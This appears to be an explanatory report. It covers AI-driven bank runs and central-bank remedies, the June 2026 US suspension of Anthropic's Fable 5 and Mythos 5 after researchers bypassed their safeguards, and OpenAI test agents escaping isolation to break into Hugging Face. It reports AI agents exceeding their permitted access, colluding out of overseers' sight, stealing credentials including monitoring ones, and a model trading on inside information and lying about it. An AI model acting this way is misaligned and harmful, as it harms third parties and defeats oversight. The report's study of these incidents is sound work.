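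The same model played all the depositors in any one game, which is an extreme case of the similarity that worries Danielsson and Uthemann. Fu and colleagues also chose the bank's finances so that failure was a real possibility, so the 77 per cent failure rate isn't a forecast. They tested private remedies instead of central-bank loans. When depositors could form coalitions that bound them to stay and required notice before leaving, the failure rate fell to 26 per cent. The remedies worked when many depositors committed early, before withdrawals began to prompt further withdrawals, which suggests that a lender would need to act early too.

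### Loans that start by themselves

The central proposal is a triggered facility, under which the central bank lends automatically once a published condition is met. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) suggests giving banks automatic access to cash and securities when certain market indicators reach preset levels. Funds and other non-banks might also qualify if they are large enough in an important market. Collateral requirements and haircuts, set in advance, would protect the central bank.

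The argument for automatic lending is that a crisis driven by AI may move faster than officials can respond. Danielsson suggests in his slides that AI systems will react to news within milliseconds or seconds, and that funding will drain away within minutes or hours. He expects the policy response and borrowing from central-bank facilities to take days or weeks. These are rough orders of magnitude, but they show the problem with arrangements that, as Danielsson and Uthemann put it in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), depend on human decisions and even committee meetings. A committee has to establish what is happening, agree on terms and perhaps get a finance ministry's approval. By then the AI systems may have finished selling. Basel III, the international banking standard, might also give too little protection, because it has banks prepare for thirty days of outflows and AI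 could move the money much faster.

A quick decision to lend helps only if the collateral and the money can also move quickly. Silicon Valley Bank's collateral did not reach the Federal Reserve in time, so even an automatic facility could not have lent against it. An attack on the payment system could likewise stop the central bank's money from reaching the banks that need it. The facility would work better against a fake video of a bank's chief executive announcing that the bank has failed, because the bank would be sound and would need cash only until people learned that the video was fake.

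### What happens when traders know the trigger

A published trigger is the opposite of constructive ambiguity, but Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* that an automatic rule can be public without encouraging much extra risk. Suppose the central bank announces that it will intervene once prices have fallen by 10 per cent. A strategy that pays off only if they fall by 15 per cent is then pointless, so AI systems that understand the rule won't converge on it. If this works, the central bank rarely has to lend. They compare this effect to short-term interest rates, which tend to follow a central bank's announcements because everyone knows it can enforce them.

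This argument works better for a central bank that buys assets than for one that lends against them. A loan lets a fund keep its bonds, but it doesn't stop others from selling theirs. A lending facility stops prices from falling further only if most sellers are firms that need cash and are allowed to borrow. It also doesn't prevent the first 10 per cent of the fall.

Danielsson and Uthemann accept that a badly designed facility would invite gaming. If AI systems learn that loans arrive once prices fall 10 per cent, they may take larger positions because the worst losses seem to be covered. Firms that would benefit from the loans might also sell a little more as prices fall, to help them reach the trigger. This need not break any rules, and the firms' systems could learn to do it from past prices without anyone intending it. Supervisors can't count on the systems to obey the rules either.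 In one experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, researchers told a language model to maximise profits within securities law, and it traded on inside information and then lied about it.

Keeping the trigger secret would not prevent gaming for long, because traders could work it out after the facility had been used a few times. Secrecy would also lose the main benefit, since a promise that investors don't know about can't persuade them to stay. Daníelsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, favours a public trigger designed to be hard to game. Such a trigger might use several indicators that no single firm can move. Lending at a high interest rate, as Bagehot recommended, would also discourage gaming.

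An automatic trigger also cannot distinguish a panic from a justified fall in prices. If prices fall by 10 per cent because the assets are worth less, the central bank would be lending against collateral that will not recover its value. The dispute over Silicon Valley Bank was about much the same distinction, and a rule is unlikely to settle such a question in seconds. The safest version would probably start with small, short loans against collateral the central bank has already valued, while people decide whether to lend more.

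### AI for the central bank

The other three proposals would help the authorities understand what private AI systems are doing. Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to have their own AI systems, trained on data from several authorities. Since these authorities often cannot legally share their data, each would train the model on its own computers and share only the resulting parameters, a method known as federated learning.

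In a crisis, such a system could simulate several interventions and then carry out the best one, either by itself or with a person watching. This would be fast, but investors could not know beforehand what the system would do, as they could with a fixed rule. The system would also have little to learn from, because Daníelsson estimates that financial crises happen once every 43 years, and each has differed in important ways from those before it. If the central bank uses the same few models as the banks it oversees, it will probably overlook the same dangers.

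If AI systems were directly linked, the central bank's system could query banks' systems on how they would respond to a fall in prices or an emergency loan. The central bank could combine the answers, send back the result and repeat the query until the responses settled. The Bank of England ran a slower exercise of this kind with human participants in 2024. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI could do it much faster, over more rounds, and perhaps without the banks having to share their data.

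The links would help show whether many banks plan to sell the same bonds to the same buyers, but the answers might not hold in a real emergency. Daníelsson himself says nobody knows how firms and authorities will behave under serious stress until it happens. A bank might also adjust its system to give answers that please its supervisor, much as banks already arrange their affairs to suit other tests.

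Public-private partnerships are mainly a way to pay for these measures. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that central banks could build systems as good as the private sector's, and expect them to hire companies instead, as they already do for fraud detection. Danielsson and Uthemann would prefer companies based in the central bank's own country, to keep control over confidential data. However, supervisors might come to depend on the same vendors as the banks, and the vendors may not want to reveal how their systems work.

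Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board have suggested adjusting central-bank lending facilities and strengthening trading halts, but they say both ideas need more analysis (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*).

### Trading halts

A market-wide trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops share trading when an index falls by a set amount. Unlike a loan, it gives nobody any cash. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, American exchanges and their regulator introduced such halts after the crash of October 1987. Supporters argued that a halt would give brokers time to contact clients and collect new instructions or extra collateral. The table compares the American rules at the time of the 2020 crash with the ones China introduced in January 2016.

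| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Index | S&P 500 | CSI 300 |
| Pause of 15 minutes | At a fall of 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent | At a move of 5 per cent |
| Market closes for the day | At a fall of 20 per cent | At a move of 7 per cent |

Most of these pauses did not apply late in the trading day. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, triggering a halt each time. On the first three days it closed lower than when the halt began, and on the 18th it recovered part of the loss. It never reached the 13 per cent level. The halts did not stop the fall, but trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

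China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the new rules, the index fell by 5 per cent and trading paused. Within minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. The same happened on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended the mechanism that evening, after four trading days. The small gap between the two thresholds probably added to the selling, because anyone still holding shares after the pause could see that they might have only minutes to sell.

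Economists call this rush to sell before a halt the magnet effect. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) describes a model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam in which prices move faster and trading increases as the market nears the trigger. The paper reports that Chinese trading data support the effect, with sellers eager to sell while buyers wait. But the crash day it examines, 26 June, seems to be from the 2015 crash, before China had market-wide halts, so the evidence probably concerns the daily price limits on individual shares.

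Other evidence has the same limitation. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) lists studies of the magnet effect in Taiwan, South Korea and China, several of them explicitly about price limits. A trader facing a limit on one share can still sell others, but a market-wide halt stops trading in all of them. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates both measures and finds that sell orders pile up around a price limit. It cites earlier work on traders hurrying to sell before a market-wide halt, but does not simulate that behaviour. The magnet effect is a reasonable explanation for what happened in China, though two days are not enough to prove it.

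*Critical Market Crashes* also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts in 1987 and some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence against halts, since those markets may have fallen further for other reasons.

AI could strengthen the magnet effect. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that halts have contained the swings caused by high-frequency trading, in which fairly simple programs trade within fractions of a second. They worry that more capable systems will anticipate a halt and move their trades to markets that are still open. A fund that needs cash and cannot sell its shares may sell its bonds instead. A stock exchange halt also does not stop depositors from withdrawing their money from a bank. A halt could still be useful alongside emergency lending, since fifteen minutes might be enough for a central bank to check that a trigger was genuine and release money it had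 already prepared to lend.

### Accidents and adversaries

Whether an automatic measure is suitable depends partly on whether anything is trying to defeat it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a 2026 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI systems that drive each other into a spiral faster than people can follow. Breaking the connection between the AI systems ends the spiral, so the breaker should act automatically and be easy to reset, like the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range.

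An AI system that is deliberately resisting control will adapt to whatever people do. Against such a system, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps, with more senior people authorising the more severe measures. Responders might begin by isolating one system, then disconnect networks or data centres, and consider cutting the power only as a last resort. They should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it too soon could undo their progress.

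He advises against automatic triggers for the most severe measures in nearly all cases, because a false alarm that shut down the power supply could itself be a catastrophe. He makes an exception for situations in which people may have lost the ability to act at all, but would still set the threshold extremely high.

A run by trading systems looks like an accident in this scheme, because each system is only protecting its own firm. But if the systems learn what triggers a halt or a loan and trade around it, they defeat the rule much as an adversary would, even if no one intends harm. Danielsson points out that a real adversary, such as a hostile state, could also wait until markets are under strain to attack a payment system, or create the strain itself by spreading a false report about a bank.

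Gruetzemacher also wants a circuit breaker that leaves systems disconnected if it fails. That default is sensible for a runaway program on one company's servers but risky for a bank whose AI manages its cash. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that regulators could safely switch off such a system during a crisis, because perhaps nobody knows how the market would work without it.

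## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted eighteen days, and both sides largely improvised. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) called the order the US government's most significant intervention yet in an AI company's operations.

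Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave it only to trusted partners, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. A method of getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

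### From release to shutdown

Most of the times in the table come from Anthropic, including its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which it published on the evening of the shutdown. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, confirms the release date. The monitoring service Pingoru copied AWS's later notice of the withdrawal in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Two of the times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

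| Date and Eastern time | Event | Who gives the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic and AWS |
| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw them | An Anthropic source, speaking to Axios |
| 5.21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| 9.26 p.m. | AWS announces that it is revoking access | AWS notice, copied by Pingoru |
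| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| Friday 26 June | Commerce allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| Tuesday 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

The 90-minute deadline applied to a request made by phone more than four hours before the order arrived, not to the order, and Anthropic let the deadline pass. Reports of the deadline come from unnamed people on Anthropic's side, one of whom spoke to Axios and one to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic and AWS needed between four and five hours to carry it out.

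The request came after Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Digital Today, summarising a Politico report, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House on 11 June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and chief of staff Susie Wiles then held an emergency meeting. Officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding, and it replied that Fable's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

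The two sides give different accounts of the calls that followed. According to the government, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took 75 minutes to come to the phone. Officials say they urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on a repair, but he asked for more time and information and promised nothing. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that its executives were in touch within 15 minutes, heard no details of the threat in the first call, and never refused to fix anything.

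These accounts are largely compatible. A company asked to withdraw its newest product within 90 minutes, on evidence it has not seen, will nearly always want more time. Officials who think a foreign intelligence service could find the same trick that afternoon will see that request as stalling. The two sides had not agreed in advance how much evidence the government had to show the company, or how long the company could take to examine it.

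### An export licence for every foreign user

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau can use those rules to tell a single company, by confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. This lets Commerce act quickly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards public restrictions.

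The letter to Anthropic was far broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to export either model to any country or to release it to a foreign national anywhere, including inside the United States. The regulations call such a release a "deemed export" because they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

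Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Although this regulation covers a short list of adversaries, Lutnick used it to restrict users in every country, including close allies.

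More fundamentally, letting somebody use a model may not be an export at all. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the model's parameters or source code. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress is also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have it.

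Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained about this practice, known as distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answer a deemed export either.

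Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule on the order.

The government seems to have chosen export law mainly because it was available. Just Security notes that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have had no option but a private directive to one company. Anthropic had already said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process. Export law was a poor substitute for such a process because it distinguishes people by nationality, while the danger officials described was what the model would do for anyone who knew the trick.

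### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic faced the threat of penalties and had no grace period, so the only sure way to comply was to suspend access for everyone.

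Even a list of approved customers would not have solved this. Mythos 5 had few users, and Anthropic knew who they were. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month, according to Wingrove and Metz. But firms like Apple and Microsoft employ many foreign nationals, and when Commerce later restored access for some organisations, it had to exempt their foreign employees explicitly. A developer could prepare for such an order by verifying its customers' citizenship in advance, though few would have seen a reason to before June 2026, and many customers would dislike it.

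Customers can also reach Anthropic's models through cloud services, so withdrawing them required a compute provider's help. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", wording that also appears in Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic made the request to comply with a government order. AWS said customers could still use all other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8. Amazon's researchers found the bypass, its chief executive reportedly alerted the White House, and its cloud business carried out part of the shutdown.

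### How serious the bypass was

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern beyond the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. If that is right, the alarm was reasonable. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release because of those abilities, and a hostile intelligence service that found the same workaround would have kept it secret.

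Anthropic replied the same evening that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws the model found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested, eight of which it named, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

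Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code. The company later described what the technique unlocked as routine defensive work, which its safeguards block only out of caution. But in a post after Fable's return, Anthropic also wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The Amazon researchers therefore seem to have obtained something the safeguards were meant to block, even if an attacker could have found the same code elsewhere.

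Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that Amazon's finding applied to other leading models too, and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

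In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said that Mythos stands out because it can work through an enormous body of code for hours, find many flaws, and write complete chains of working exploits. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to do that. It got past a filter that, Stamos said, GPT-5.5 doesn't have. Stamos works for an AI security start-up, and many of the signatories probably wanted to use the model, so they had an interest in the outcome. Stamos also thought Anthropic had helped cause the panic by playing up how dangerous Mythos was.

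Outsiders have checked only part of this. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Anthropic had shared the report with her, and she signed the open letter. In the interview with Stamos, Hendrix said independent researchers who analysed the report had concluded that the bypass was not a full jailbreak, which would have been the worst case. This supports the claim that the bypass was narrow. The comparison with other models relies mainly on Anthropic's own test, though anyone who has the report should be able to repeat it easily.

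The government has offered less. The NSA gave its opinion privately, and the claim about Mythos's full abilities rests on unnamed officials. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's findings, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Commerce acted over a weakness in safeguards that its own testers thought highly of.

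The public evidence suggests that the bypass was minor. Officials may have known more than they disclosed, and there could be a broader jailbreak that nobody has reported. Anthropic says it expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But that would be a reason for caution about every model with comparable abilities. Stamos offered a charitable explanation, that officials overreacted to something they did not fully understand, and a less charitable one, that they were punishing a company they disliked. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models, and because officials published no reasons for the order, people were bound to suspect punishment.

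### The terms of return

Although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, it came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. This is the allowlist described in the first section, except that the government chose the names. Lutnick reserved the right to change them "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

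To bring Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that Fable's answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but too little to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and Fable notifies the user. The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique and does not show how well Fable would resist a new one.

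Anthropic also expects the classifier to block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to CyberScoop, this will probably make Fable harder to use for defensive security, the use the experts wrote their letter to protect.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, and the second condition is vague enough to cover almost anything.

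Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. When it finds a significant jailbreak, it will quickly tell officials and share the new safeguard for testing. It also promised staff and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research, without giving a figure, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

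None of these terms dealt with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals, and Fable returned to users around the world. Although the order had restricted who could use the model, the remedy restricted what the model would do. A developer can apply that kind of restriction while a model is running, so Anthropic could perhaps have crudely blocked the reported behaviour within hours and refined the filter later. The public accounts do not show whether anyone proposed this on 12 June.

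### A scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

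- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

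The sum gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if no quick repair exists, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of undefended systems. The capability gain would have been high and the jailbreak serious. A jailbreak with the same result today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

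By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would also be CJS-0, because other models could do everything it unlocked. The NSA would presumably have scored the capability gain higher. If the two sides had had the scale on 12 June, they could at least have seen that they disagreed about the capability gain, and tested the other models to settle it. The draft leaves open who should do the scoring, and the developer has an interest in a low score.

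Because the scale measures a jailbreak against the tools already available, it can also miss a rise in overall danger. If several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers can already do and scores close to zero. The scale is also more a guide for developers than for governments. Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, but the draft does not set a level at which a government should take a model off the market.

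### What nobody had settled beforehand

Several parts of the government were involved in the decision. White House and Treasury officials ran the calls, Lutnick signed the letter, and the president approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account that the Washington Examiner summarises. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

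There was also no written trigger for recalling a model. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, but it was ten days old. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Officials then changed their minds within three days, without saying what finding would justify a recall. Stamos contrasted this with aviation, where Boeing knows why the regulator has grounded one of its aircraft and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again.

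The government also improvised its choice of measure. It went from a phone request to a worldwide licence requirement in an afternoon, without trying an intermediate step. A graduated response would have offered several milder steps first, such as blocking the reported behaviour or limiting Fable to verified business customers while the NSA and Anthropic compared evidence. Anthropic's reluctance on the phone may have convinced officials that it would not take even a mild step voluntarily, but they had asked only for the most severe one.

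No one had arranged in advance who would pay for the losses, so they fell on whoever lost access. Their size is hard to establish, and nobody seems to have published an estimate. Stamos thought customers had been lucky, because Fable had been available for only a few days and few of them had built it into anything important. Older models also kept running as substitutes. He said that if the government had withdrawn Opus 4.8, company systems would have failed around the world. The loss of Mythos may have mattered more. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments were already using it to find weaknesses in critical systems and had no say in the order.

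The suspension ended through negotiation. US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz, but the public never learned what that required. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his criteria and the name of whoever would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for an answer by 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned.

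This uncertainty has given the government some leverage. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary arrangement. Constructive ambiguity has much the same effect on banks, and the same drawback, because companies can't do much to avoid an order if they don't know what would trigger it.

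Five Democratic senators pressed the administration again on 3 August. In their letter, which Sen. Mark Warner's office reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they accepted that officials may have had real security concerns and that government must be able to act quickly. They asked how the administration will distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and which officials will decide. They also asked whether a company will get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal.

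The senators warned that sudden withdrawals will push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. They did not name the laboratory or show that the order caused the rise. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days. That period ended in early September, and the administration does not appear to have published a reply.

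## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents had attacked anyone.

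Most of what is publicly known about OpenAI's response comes from the technical report it published on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimate that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their remit did not include OpenAI's handling of the incident.

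### From the first warnings to the public statement

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages on a shared server and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

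On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had crashed the server, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they knew about and reported the main one to JFrog, which makes the server software. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise what the message board meant. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

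The agents obtained their first credentials from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's security tools raised signals, but nobody connected them during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face then rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model was involved.

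OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI received another alert about ExploitGym. While investigating it on Monday, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public about the intrusion on 21 July.

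The table gives the delay at each step, calculated from the two companies' dates.

| Step | Delay | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's responders find the message board; agents enter Hugging Face | 14 days | A rule that stops a test when agents cross its boundaries |
| Agents steal the first Hugging Face credentials; last recorded action | About 58 hours | Alerts that reach someone at weekends |
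| Last recorded action; Hugging Face tells the public | 3 days | An agreed template for a first notice |
| Hugging Face tells the public; OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible | 4 days | An exchange of technical evidence |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July; responders begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes | An automatic stop |
| OpenAI's finding; its public statement | 1 day | Probably nothing |
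| OpenAI's finding; end of all training and use of the main model involved | 5 days | A tool for stopping one model everywhere |
| OpenAI's public statement; its full report | 36 days | A shorter early report |

### What the companies could have arranged

A shared list of emergency contacts would probably have saved little time, because the companies were already in touch by 17 July. They needed a reason to compare evidence. An agreement could have given them one if it required Hugging Face to send the main AI developers the server names, accounts and stolen credentials from an attack, and each developer to search its own systems for them within a day. If Hugging Face had sent these details on Tuesday 14 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server by Wednesday, five days earlier than it did. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found the server name in its logs, which is uncertain.

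During those five days, the attack on Hugging Face was over, but OpenAI was still running the tests. On 19 July, agents used keys left over from the earlier activity to regain control of the shared server, then took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Between that day's alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

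A legal reporting deadline that ran from the discovery of the incident would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI went public one day after making the connection. A deadline for reporting near misses could have helped more. By 5 July, OpenAI had found a serious compromise in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. It told JFrog about the software flaw, but a duty to report the escape within 72 hours would have required it to tell someone outside the company about the escape by 8 July. That person might have asked why the tests had already resumed.

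A monitoring agreement could have helped as early as May. OpenAI's agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials from 13 May, and on 26 May they requested access to two restricted datasets on the site. Under such an agreement, a developer could warn a website before running hacking tests built on material the site hosts, and the site could report unexpected activity from the developer's systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face would then each have had a reason to check the part of the evidence they held.

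Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers, and says it then finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. Developers of hosted models could also approve incident responders in advance so that safeguards don't block their work.

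### Stopping the model and starting it again

OpenAI expanded its response over nine days. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and cut most of the test environment's network access. By 23 July it had shut down all known work using the main model's family and locked away the parameters. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. To stop faster, OpenAI would have needed a way to find every job using a given model, which it is now developing.

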